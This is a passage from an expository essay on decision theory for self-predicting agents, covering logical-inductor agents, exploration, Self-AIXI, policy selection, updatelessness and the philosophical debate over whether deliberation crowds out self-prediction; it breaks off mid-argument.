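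This property forces the market to learn. For example, a program might return 1 every day but take a very long time to run. If shares in "the program returns 1 today" kept selling at 70 cents, a trader could buy one every day and make 30 cents on each, without limit. So the price must approach $1, often long before anyone has finished running the program. If instead a third of the program's outputs are 1s, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, the price settles near 33 cents.

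An agent that consults the market is also a program, so the market prices sentences about its output too. The agent needs the prices of day n to run on day n, so the market has to price "the agent takes the $5 today" before that run can finish. In this mild sense the agent does not know its output when it evaluates its actions. But the price may already be very close to 0 or 1, because the agent has done the same thing every day so far.

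### A bet that never comes due

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives an agent of this kind the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a $5 bill with utility 0.5 and a $10 bill with utility 1. Each day the agent reads from the market the expected utility given that it takes the $5 and the expected utility given that it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if the first is higher, and otherwise takes the $10.

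One would hope that the agent ends up taking the $10. There is a logical inductor with which it takes the $5 forever.

The failure depends on how traders bet on conditional claims, which they do by building de Finetti's called-off bet out of shares. To bet on B given A at a price of 30 cents, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells 0.3 of a share of A. If A is false, neither share pays anything. If A and B are both true, the trader gains 70 cents, and if A is true and B is false, it loses 30 cents.

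Now let one trader start with most of the money in the market. Every day it uses conditional bets to hold the expected utility of the $5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and that of the $10 at about 0, which is not. The agent takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate, and its second bet lapses because the agent did not take the $10. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. The other traders don't have enough money to move the estimates much. (Garrabrant assumes that the prover establishes each day's result before the next market opens. If it is slower, the trader can use a sparser sequence of days.)

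A richer rival would have little reason to correct the mistake. Suppose a share in "the agent takes the $10" costs 0.0001, and a share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets utility 1" costs 0.000001. Dividing the second price by the first gives the $10 an expected utility of about 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. A rival that thinks the second share is underpriced can buy it, but the share pays nothing because the agent takes the $5. As the agent keeps taking the $5, both prices tend to 0, and their ratio can stay wrong.

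Garrabrant regards this as the same phenomenon as spurious proofs, and the two are closely alike. In both, a false estimate of the value of taking the $10 persists because the agent acts on it. But here the agent need not be certain that it will refuse the $10. Both actions must have a probability above 0, or the agent could not compare them. The no-certainty version of ignorance is therefore not enough for the agent to choose well, even in a problem this simple and with no troll.

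A commenter, William_S, asked whether adding wealthy traders that bet on every action could repair the market by keeping each action's probability from falling below some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this would not make the misleading trader lose money. Its bets on the $10 are settled only if the agent takes the $10, and a higher price for the sentence "the agent takes the $10" doesn't make the agent take it.

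Slepnev remarked that agents with a halting oracle don't have this problem, so it may come from approximating such agents. Eisenstat agreed in the case of the two bills. If the market gives probability 1 to whatever the prover has proved, and respects simple logical implications, it will use the code of the universe to value the $10 correctly. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action yields and must generalise from experience.

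### Random choices without a coin

The usual repair is exploration. Garrabrant's version adds two clauses ahead of the comparison, with ε as a small number:

1. If the price of "the agent takes the $5" is below ε, take the $5.
2. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" is below ε, take the $10.
3. Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected utility.

The first two clauses are the chicken rule with "nearly certain" in place of "proved". Unlike the chicken rule in a sound theory, these clauses do get triggered.

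The program contains no random element, yet its exploration looks random to the market. The reason is easier to see in a simpler program that goes left if the price of "this program goes left today" is below 1/2, and otherwise goes right. If the price stayed at 0.6, the program would always go right, and a trader could sell the share at 60 cents every day and never pay out. If the price stayed at 0.4, the program would always go left, and a trader could buy the share at 40 cents every day and collect $1. Traders have no such profit only if the price tends to 1/2. With another threshold p in place of 1/2, the program looks like a biased coin that lands on "left" with probability p.

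With this coin, the proportion of left turns need not converge to 1/2, but it must come arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often. The same holds on any easily computed subset of days. Very long runs of left turns are possible, provided that no efficient trader can profit from them.

Other simple programs use their self-predictions to win a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The table gives the price at which "this program goes left" eventually settles. Programs that explore do so 1% of the time.

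| Rule | Long-run probability of "left" |
|---|---|
| Go left if the probability of "left" is below 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Go left if the probability of "left" is below p | p |
| Take the direction with the higher chance of winning | 1, or 0 if the market undervalues left and nothing tests it |
| The same, with exploration | 0.99 |
| Copy the predicted distribution of one's own actions, given a win | 0.99 with exploration |

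Under the last rule, the program works out what it probably did given that it won, then acts with those same probabilities. Since left wins twice as often as right, conditioning on a win doubles the odds of left each time, from even to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. The prediction stays unchanged only when the probability of left is 0 or 1. Exploration keeps that probability above 0, so the program ends up where the ordinary exploring program does.

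With the two bills and ε at 1%, the agent starts out taking the $5 because of the wealthy trader. The price of "takes the $10" falls to 0.01, and from then on exploration makes the agent take the $10 about one day in a hundred. On each of those days the trader's bet is settled, and the trader loses about 1 for every contract it holds. If the trader can cover 50 such losses, it is bankrupt after about 5,000 days. The estimate for the $10 then rises and the agent switches. After that the agent takes the $5 about one day in a hundred and averages $9.95 a day.

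Exploration costs only five cents a day here, but Garrabrant points out that an occasional bad action could be disastrous in other problems. Shrinking the exploration rate, say to 1/n on day n, fails because a trader can then block exploration on infinitely many days for a small total loss. Suppose the wealthy trader undervalues the $10 only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a second trader holds the price of "takes the $10" just above 1/n on those days, so the agent doesn't explore and takes the $5. For each share it holds, the second trader loses 10 cents, then 1 cent, then a tenth of a cent, or about 11 cents in all. With a fixed rate of 1%, it would lose a cent per share each time, with no limit on the total.

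Any rate that falls to 0 in an easily computed way has this weakness, because the traders can pick days that are sparse enough. A more careful scheme explores infinitely often on every easily computed set of days, while the overall proportion of exploratory days still tends to 0.

### What acting at random teaches

Exploration causes a more serious problem than occasionally taking the wrong bill. The agent can now take the $5 either because it expects more from doing so or because an exploration clause made it. Everything it learns about an action it rarely takes comes from the second kind of case. But an action can have different consequences depending on why the agent took it, especially when something in the world responds to a prediction of what the agent will do.

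Garrabrant's example adds a bonus to the two bills. Besides the bill, the agent receives $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. At an exploration rate of 1%, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff on a day it takes the $5 | Payoff on a day it takes the $10 | Average |
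|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 (bonus $1) | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |
| Takes the $5 (bonus $99) | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |

An agent that usually took the $5 would earn almost ten times as much as one that usually took the $10. But each day the bonus is fixed before the agent chooses, and the market price doesn't reflect whether the agent is about to explore. Within each row, taking the $10 earns $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, and this habit lowers the bonus to $1.

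If the predictor could foresee what the agent does on exploratory days, an exploratory $5 would bring $105 and an ordinary $10 only $10, so the agent would learn to take the $5 instead. What the agent learns from exploring therefore depends on whether others can predict its action. Exploring unpredictably made its estimates reliable, but it also keeps the agent from learning what it would gain by being predictable.

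The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so they earn a high reward. The agent therefore learns to defect, which the opponent comes to expect.

*Predictable Exploration* considers a remedy: exploring on a schedule that others can foresee. But if the agent's own market can predict the schedule too, the action on each day becomes certain, and the market's estimates for the other actions are again unreliable or undefined. And in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates on certain days invites the other player to defect on those days, so the agent learns that cooperation is bad. The post instead proposes choosing a policy at an early stage of the market.

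A commenter there describes both exploration and the chicken rule as cutting every link between the agent and whatever might predict it. Some of those links are worth keeping, such as one that lets a partner foresee that the agent will cooperate. This is probably the best short statement of the drawback of enforced ignorance.

### AIXI with a model of itself

A separate line of work starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It isn't computable, and it treats itself as outside the environment, with no beliefs about its own program.

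In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also keeps a weighted mixture of policies and uses it as a self-model to predict its own future behaviour. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without planning far ahead. As the agent updates its self-model to predict its improved choices, its estimates come to reflect them.

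Self-AIXI's model of the environment takes the action as an input, so the agent can estimate the next reward after an action without dividing by the probability of taking it. Self-knowledge therefore causes less trouble than it does for the agent with the market. The estimate can still be wrong if the agent never takes the action.

The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI comes to behave as well as AIXI, but its proof assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. This is a substantial assumption, because the policy depends on the mixture, and adding the policy to the mixture changes the policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of policies for which the assumption holds. The paper uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the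 output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Where a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random, much as the market settles on 1/2. With this oracle, the paper proves that some version of Self-AIXI, which may randomise, belongs to its own class of hypotheses.

This shows that consistent self-prediction is possible, but not that the agent learns the value of actions it never takes. To show that, the 2023 proof also assumed a limit on how wrong the agent's estimates can be outside its usual behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown this condition to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

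Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, replace the condition with exploration. Their Self-AIXI takes a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action that looks best. They prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy, its expected reward eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible. The margin depends on τ and doesn't vanish, because the agent never stops exploring.

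The proof uses exploration to bound the agent's errors about actions it rarely takes. With two actions and an exploration rate τ of 1%, the agent takes each action at least 0.5% of the time. If its predictions about its actual future are off by at most β, its estimates for the next action are off by less than 2β/0.005, or 400β. For an action one step further along an unusual path, the bound is 80,000β. These factors are large, but β tends to 0 as the agent learns, so its estimates eventually become accurate for any fixed number of steps. Without exploration, the divisor would be 0 and the proof would give no bound.

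Kim and Lee also describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each of its actions. It meets the same standard if it explores. But its predictions concern the policy that produced its data. When it learns from another policy's data, it may choose actions that would be good only if that policy also chose the later actions. Kim and Lee prove that it can then remain permanently short of the best result.

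### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Other agents use a single model to predict both actions and observations, so their own actions become evidence about the world.

An agent that tries to learn its environment and its own actions together may fail to learn the environment if it cannot predict itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that treats the whole history of actions and observations as the output of one unknown computable process. The agent's own policy is not computable in the required sense, so it lies outside the agent's hypotheses. They therefore consider the worst case, in which the actions could be anything. In their example, the environment repeats each action back as the next observation, and for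 some sequences of actions the agent never fully learns this rule. Each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it, which may be wrong about the environment.

A standard adjustment, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, prevents the failure in every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the unadjusted agent would ever choose one of the damaging sequences itself, so the result is more a warning about the method than a prediction of the agent's behavior.

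In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with beliefs about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its environment. They first assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, and later construct agents for which this holds. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own actions. The agent can become almost certain of what it will do and still compare its options, as long as it gives every action a probability above 0. They call this requirement a grain of uncertainty, and the agent meets it if its hypotheses include one universe in which everything happens at random.

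In the limit, an agent that always does the same thing gives its other actions probability 0, so its predictions about what would follow from them are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define these predictions by taking a sequence of models that each leave some uncertainty, then taking the limit of their conditional predictions as the uncertainty disappears. The limit depends on which events the models give this vanishing probability to. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma and both cooperate. If the models give probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting, then in the limit the agent believes that if it defected, the other would too, so it cooperates. If the models instead give probability ε to the agent defecting alone, it expects to gain by defecting.

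Initial beliefs can also serve the purpose that exploration served for the agent with the market. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is its copy. Both defect at first, and every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. With these payoffs, each cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is 10%, that happens when a policy drawn at random from its hypotheses would have had less than one chance in nine of defecting in every round so far. If too many of those policies defect forever, the agents never start cooperating. When they do start, neither has tried cooperating before,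 so each estimates the payoff from the assumption that a copy would act the same way.

Beliefs that don't come from trying an action can just as easily be bad. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy looks best and which its experience never contradicts. An agent that always takes the $5 only has to believe that the $10 is worthless, which is another form of the wealthy trader's bet. Bayesian agents explore somewhat when they expect the information to be useful, but an agent convinced that every departure from its habits ends in catastrophe doesn't expect exploring to help. One possible remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Adapting this method to agents that include themselves in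 their hypotheses is still an open problem.

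## Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning

The chicken rule and exploration both keep an agent unsure of its action while it compares its options. Another approach is to make the comparison earlier. The agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy, which assigns an action to each thing it might later learn. It then does the rest of its thinking and takes the action that the policy assigns to the results.

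Deliberation can therefore come logically earlier than the output it determines. When the agent compares policies, it has not yet worked out the facts that the chosen policy will respond to, and nothing it has derived so far settles its action. But the choice of policy is also an output of the agent's program, so the agent has to evaluate its policies without knowing which one it will choose. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states this condition for agents that evaluate a policy by supposing that they follow it. The supposition is "neither a contradiction nor a tautology" if the agent does not already know the details of its policy. An agent that chooses early still needs this ignorance, but it can meet the requirement more easily.

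### One market, consulted twice

*Predictable Exploration* contains a first sketch of the idea, and Demski (2017, posting as abramdemski), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, works it out for agents that use a logical inductor. On problem number n, such an agent could run its market to stage n and act on the prices. Instead it first stops at a much earlier stage f(n), which might be the logarithm of n. Let m stand for f(n), and let Eₘ be the expected value according to the market's prices at stage m. A policy is a program that reads the prices of stage n and returns an action. The agent then works as follows:

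1. For each policy p on its list, compute Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p), the expected utility given that the agent follows p.
2. Adopt the policy with the highest value. In occasional exploratory rounds, adopt one from the list at random instead.
3. Run the market on to stage n, feed its prices to the policy, and return the resulting action.

The formula uses x instead of n because the early market may have no prices for sentences about n. Suppose n is 2¹⁰²⁴ and f is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down. The early market stops at stage 1,024, but n has 1,025 binary digits, so a sentence that names it may be too long for anyone to have traded in it yet. The agent therefore asks about an unspecified problem x that has the same early stage as n, so x could be any number from 2¹⁰²⁴ to just below 2¹⁰²⁵. Demski doesn't expect this vagueness to do much harm, because the policy can look up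 sentences about the real n when it runs.

The early market cannot predict the exploratory rounds, so every policy on the list keeps a probability above 0. Programs that think for longer than m stages may well be able to predict them. When the agent tries a policy, it therefore learns what happens if others can predict that policy. The agent with the $100 bonus never learned this because it explored unpredictably.

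The list of policies has to grow with n so that the best one eventually gets onto it, but it must grow slowly. Among thousands of poorly tested policies, some will have estimates that are much too high, and step 2 picks the highest. If this makes the winner's estimate too high by δ on average, a trader could profit by betting against every policy whose estimate is within some distance smaller than δ of the top, but only if it has time to go through the list. Demski thinks it quite likely that some rate of growth is slow enough, but does not calculate one.

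With two bills on the table, this agent eventually takes the $10, because exploration sometimes makes it adopt a policy of taking the $10, and the market's prices come to reflect what that policy earns. Most useful policies are short. For example, "Take the action with the highest expected value at stage n" only requires comparing a few prices, so the agent can choose this policy early and leave almost all the thinking until later.

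### A coin toss in arithmetic

Choosing early matters when later knowledge would lead the agent to choose worse. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Nesov posed in 2009, a coin toss decides whether a reliable predictor asks the agent for money or may give it money. The coin can be replaced by a fact of arithmetic, such as whether a very distant digit of π is even or odd. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

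Before the agent computes the digit, it assigns probability one half to the digit being even and one half to it being odd. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the agent knows the digit is even, paying loses $100. An agent that chooses its action at stage n therefore refuses, while an agent that chose its policy at stage f(n) pays, provided the market at that earlier stage could not yet compute the digit.

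The agent can still choose to pay if the early market isn't evenly balanced. If the market assigns probability q to an even digit, paying has an expected value of 10,000(1 − q) − 100q dollars, which is positive for any q below 100/101. The agent refuses only if the early market already assigns an even digit a probability of about 99% or more.

How hard the digit must be to compute depends on how long the market's traders can run. Demski lets them run for a time exponential in the stage number, so that the early market assigns good probabilities to the relevant sentences. If f is logarithmic, these traders can finish any calculation that takes a fixed power of n steps, so the digit must be harder to compute than that.

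Whether the agent should want to pay is open to dispute. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the gain "mixed-upside" because it goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in when it decides. With an ordinary coin, those selves at least had a chance of existing. But if the digit is even, it was always even, and the $4,950 reflects only what the early market had not worked out.

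The predictor must also reason about a logical impossibility, because it decides whether to hand over $10,000 by working out what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* points out that an agent that already knows the digit might profit from this. If the digit is odd, the agent adopts a policy of paying when asked, which brings in $10,000 and costs almost nothing because the agent is nearly certain that nobody will ask. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay. But this works only if the agent in the predictor's imagined world still computes the true digit.

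A predictor could try to alter those calculations too. According to the post, it cannot do so cleanly, because a logical inductor contains traders that compute digits of π in countless ways, some heavily disguised. Two agents with the same policy could then fare differently, depending on whether the predictor's changes reach the traders with the most money. The post concludes that the problem is unfair, since it rewards agents for how they think instead of what they do. *In defense of open-minded UDT* takes the other view, that if the digit is even in the imagined world, the agent would eventually find it to be even. It suggests that a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor may be a better test.

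### A predictor slower than the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. The agent runs to stage n, and the predictor runs to a stage g(n), well before n. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. Because the agent runs to a later stage, it can calculate what the predictor did.

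An agent that decides at stage n knows what is in the second box. Whatever is there, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor cannot follow the agent's long calculation, but it can still predict the choice, because an agent like this takes both boxes every time. The predictor therefore leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose the agent chooses its policy at a stage f(n), well before g(n). The early market's prices leave the prediction uncertain, but they assign a high probability to the predictor being able to repeat the short calculation that picks the policy. If the policy is "always take one box", the predictor foresees this and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the policy is "do whatever looks best at stage n", the agent gets $1,000. The agent adopts the one-box policy and keeps to it at stage n, when it knows that both boxes contain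 money. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, the version of the agent that gives up the extra $1,000 also receives the million.

The agent can do very slightly better than always taking one box if the predictor uses a 95% threshold. If it takes one box 96% of the time, and its choices look random to the predictor, it averages $1,000,040. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point added to the agent's chance of taking both boxes costs $10,000 and gains $10, so the best policy is always to take one box.

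Nesov proposed a different remedy in 2012, for agents that search for proofs. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts that it takes both if it finds no proof. To keep the agent ignorant of this prediction as well as of its own action, Nesov adds a clause modelled on the diagonal step that hides the action from the agent's proof search. If the agent finds within M steps that the predictor expects it to take one box, it takes both. The predictor would then have proved something false, so if the predictor's theory is sound, the agent cannot discover a prediction of one-boxing within M steps. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could run, so an agent that decides within this limit may be simple enough for the predictor to follow, though Nesov does not prove that it is.

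With proofs, "earlier" and "later" can also conflict, because a stronger logic can make proofs shorter. In Demski's 2018 post, logical time therefore has two dimensions, the length of the proofs a reasoner can reach and the strength of its logic. The agent is later than the predictor in proof length but earlier in logical strength. In its own weaker logic, the agent sees that the prediction has a short derivation and concludes that its choice cannot influence the prediction. An outside observer can see that agents would do better by acting as if they controlled the prediction.

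Logical inductors mostly avoid this conflict, because a market that runs for long enough learns to predict what stronger logics prove. An early market can therefore trust a predictor because of similar cases, even if it cannot check the predictor's proofs.

An agent that relies on proofs has no such source of trust, so it can't imitate policy selection by running a small proof search before a large one. Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and the predictor, which may also assume that PA is consistent, searches briefly for a proof that the agent takes one box. An agent that always stopped very early would do well here. It could prove that if it takes one box, there is a short proof of this for the predictor to find, and so the box contains $1,000,000. But it would also stop early on problems where a longer search would help.

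To stop early only when doing so is beneficial, the agent would have to prove that waiting is worse. It would need to know that the predictor can still predict whatever the agent does now, and that the predictor will not prove anything false in the time available. Otherwise the agent might wait, take both boxes and find them both full. The obvious way to check that the predictor will prove nothing false is to go through everything it could prove, but this takes at least as long as the predictor's own search, and by then the agent is no longer predictable. The bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any length of proof search is both short enough to keep the agent predictable and long enough to complete the proof.

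### How early is early enough

Policy selection gives the right answers in these examples only if f(n) is early enough that the agent doesn't yet know the digit or the prediction, but late enough that its beliefs are no longer chaotic. The theorems about logical inductors describe long-run behavior, and the probabilities at the first few stages can be almost anything. A slower-growing f lets the agent handle easier coins and weaker predictors, but n must then be larger before its policies become sensible. Demski regards this trade-off as real, and calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how to choose f.

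An agent may have some knowledge from the start. In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an unrelated utility function, and runs it only after checking that it will plant them. The agent finds planting a nuisance but prefers it to never having existed. If it can choose its policy before it knows whether it exists, it chooses to plant. But if its starting axioms describe the agent itself or include its sensory observations, it may infer its own existence before any policy choice, in which case no value of f is early enough.

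Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could choose the stage for itself. The market at stage f(f(n)) would decide how to use the market at stage f(n), which would then decide how to use the market at stage n. With n equal to 2¹⁰²⁴, a market that has run for ten stages would decide how to use one that has run for 1,024. Demski replied that it seems better to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when choosing its policy. An AI might give up control to entities that we do not think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, added that extra levels give more protection from harmful knowledge but also give more power to a very early and silly market. In Soto's view, there is no general answer to how fast f should grow, because an agent can know which information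 to use only if it has already thought about that information or was lucky enough to start with the right beliefs.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and predictors at the start and immediately decide how to handle them. But a market in its first stages cannot reliably recognise these problems.

Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) attributes the difficulty to a tension in updateless decision theory. The theory tells an agent to choose its policy before updating on any information, but thinking longer is also a kind of updating. One variant, UDT 2, lets the agent decide as it goes how long to think before committing. It still needs early beliefs good enough to keep it from choosing a policy too soon. Ideally, those beliefs would account for their own unreliability and leave room for everything the agent might later work out. Demski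 reports that nobody has found beliefs like this.

What the agent should know before it commits may depend on the predictor. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example in which an agent that is willing to pay loses $1 if a bit is 0 and wins $2 if it is 1. The agent can first look at a hint that matches the bit 75% of the time. If it commits to paying without looking, it averages ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and agrees to pay only when the hint is 1, it averages $1.25 in those cases and nothing in the others, or about $0.63 overall. So it should look first if the predictor keeps the hint the same when imagining the other value of the bit. If the predictor changes the hint too, the agent does better to commit before looking.

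Demski and colleagues reach the same rule with a biased coin and some practice tosses. If the predictor takes the practice tosses as given, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. But if the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should act as if it had seen none. They would like an agent to treat its calculations the same way, using its results unless it has a good reason not to. This would limit the damage from early beliefs, which they call "terrible".

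This seems the most promising answer to the problem of choosing f, because it replaces a fixed stage with a test of relevance. But nobody has yet made it work for logical facts. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent thinks for longer, since its beliefs can change without new outside evidence. Treating the whole later list of prices as the observation raises another problem, because a sentence stating them all is far too long for the early market to trade in. Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor with extra rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further constraints would be enough.

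### Bound by an earlier self

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) objects that a single early mistake in mathematics could permanently commit an updateless agent to a foolish plan. The objection applies only partly to Demski's agent, which chooses a new policy for each problem. The early stage at which it chooses advances as n grows, so its mistakes should fade over the series. Within one long problem, though, the policy stays fixed. The agent can escape a bad choice only if the policy lets it reconsider, for instance by checking at stage n how another policy would do and copying it.

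The 2025 post favors an agent that uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. Such an agent would do well on problems it foresaw, and might have to learn a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should bind itself at all. But if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it might still bind itself in near-total ignorance. According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, this kind of agent can handle logical coins by going back to the logical beliefs it held when it made its commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness* would let an agent reopen a commitment when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. The agent would revise its original beliefs to include that possibility, then work out what it would have committed to.

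Demski and colleagues also ask when an agent would be content to leave its later choices alone. They prove that, under several assumptions, one form of updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites one of its other choices. The agent can rely on choices it cannot yet predict, knowing only that they will come from its own decision rule. They admit that one assumption is rather strong, because the agent has to estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it knew what the choice was. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

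An agent that chooses its policy early doesn't have to avoid information. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says that an updateless agent learns whatever it can and responds as its earlier self would have wanted: "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". This is right for the stage at which the agent acts. By then, an agent whose policy is always to take one box can know what the boxes contain, and even that it will take one box. This knowledge does no harm because the agent is no longer comparing actions.

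The reply to Yudkowsky is that the agent must still decide in advance which information its action will depend on, and it can decide wrongly. It cannot wait until it knows more, because the decision would then depend on everything it had learned. The ignorance claim therefore holds for the choice of policy, even where it fails for the action.

A commenter in the same discussion argued instead that an agent should use everything it can calculate and be updateless only about what it observes, so that it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose money on logical coins, but expected these to be rare. The reply was that calculation and observation are hard to separate cleanly, and that other agents might exploit anyone who gave up the advantage of committing early.

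### When everyone wants to go first

That advantage is easiest to see in the game of chicken. If one driver has visibly committed to going straight, the other does best to swerve. Being earlier in logical time therefore helps more than being cleverer. In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a human reader considers playing against a program that has far more computing power and can simulate the reader's decision. The reader would go straight, expecting the program to predict this and swerve.

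Demski writes that deciding earlier is always at least as good for an agent if one of its options is to decide later. But when two agents reason this way, each tries to choose its policy before the other, and neither can look at what the other is doing without falling behind. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an action, but it has less time to think and must use simpler methods that the other can predict. The agents are like people trying to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's.

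Demski suspects that agents have to learn about each other to cooperate, and that an agent that refuses to update on its own reasoning cannot learn about others. One possible response is to have the agent learn which problems reward being updateless, instead of requiring it to be updateless from the start.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes pairs of programs that can read each other's code and in which each program makes its action depend on the other's, much as the two cooperating copies of DupocBot do. Neither program's choice comes before the other's, so a single sequence of earlier and later stages does not describe them well.

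### The troll at an earlier stage

Choosing a policy early does not get the agent across the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem. In Demski's version for policy selection, the agent gets 5 for staying off the bridge, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge. The troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses in an exploratory round.

Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses in round n, then U = 0". Suppose the theorem prover behind the early market has proved L by stage f(n), and suppose the agent crosses. The early market then values crossing at about 0 and staying off at 5, so its highest-valued policy does not cross. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = 0. This shows that if the prover has proved L by stage f(n), then L is true, and an argument from Löb's theorem again yields L. The argument holds once n is large enough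 for the early prices to reflect what the prover has proved. From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, even if it started out believing that crossing was safe.

Choosing a smaller f can help with the coin, but it may only delay this problem. Each problem in a series can have its own coin, and these coins can become harder to compute faster than the early market improves. The argument about the bridge is the same for every large n, so any f that keeps growing eventually reaches a stage at which the market has found it. If f stopped growing, the market might never find the proof, but the agent would choose every later policy with the same poor beliefs.

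Demski only sketched the proof, credited its main ideas to Eisenstat, and had not checked every detail. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested testing it on a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial money is determined to cross. Demski answered that if the price of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as the prover proves it, this trader would lose all its money when the proof appeared. Other logical inductors come to believe proved sentences quickly but not immediately. Demski conceded that this difference might block the proof, though he would find that surprising.

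## The person asked to bet on their own choice

Philosophers argued about the ignorance claim for human beings decades before anyone stated it for programs. As *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes the debate, the question is whether someone can treat an action as a live option and also assign a probability to doing it. Isaac Levi, who thought not, gave that answer its slogan: "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two claims behind the slogan:

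- The weak thesis: someone making a choice does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options.
- The strong thesis: someone making a choice gives the options no probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is the no-certainty version of the ignorance claim, and the strong thesis is the no-probability version. Many people have defended some form of the weak thesis, including the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosophers Richard Jeffrey, Frederic Schick and Levi. The main defenders of the strong thesis are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn. Rabinowicz rejects it, and so does Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

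Both theses normally concern only the choice a person is making now. Levi has no objection to someone giving a 70% chance to ordering red wine next Tuesday, and onlookers can put probabilities on other people's choices. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he prefers a slightly different weak thesis, that each option must be a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything the person is certain of. Someone choosing from infinitely many equally likely options could give each one probability 0 without ruling any out, though the difference hardly matters when there are only two options.

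### A bet on the worse option

Spohn's 1977 argument relies on a standard way of measuring a person's probability for an event, which is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If they consider 45 a fair price for a bet that pays 100, their betting rate, and so their probability, is 0.45. The rate should be the same for small bets and large ones.

Suppose a person can do A, which is worth 5 to them, or B, which is worth 10, and someone offers them a bet on A. They can win it just by doing A, which costs them the 5 they would have gained by doing B instead. So the bet is worth taking if its net gain is more than 5:

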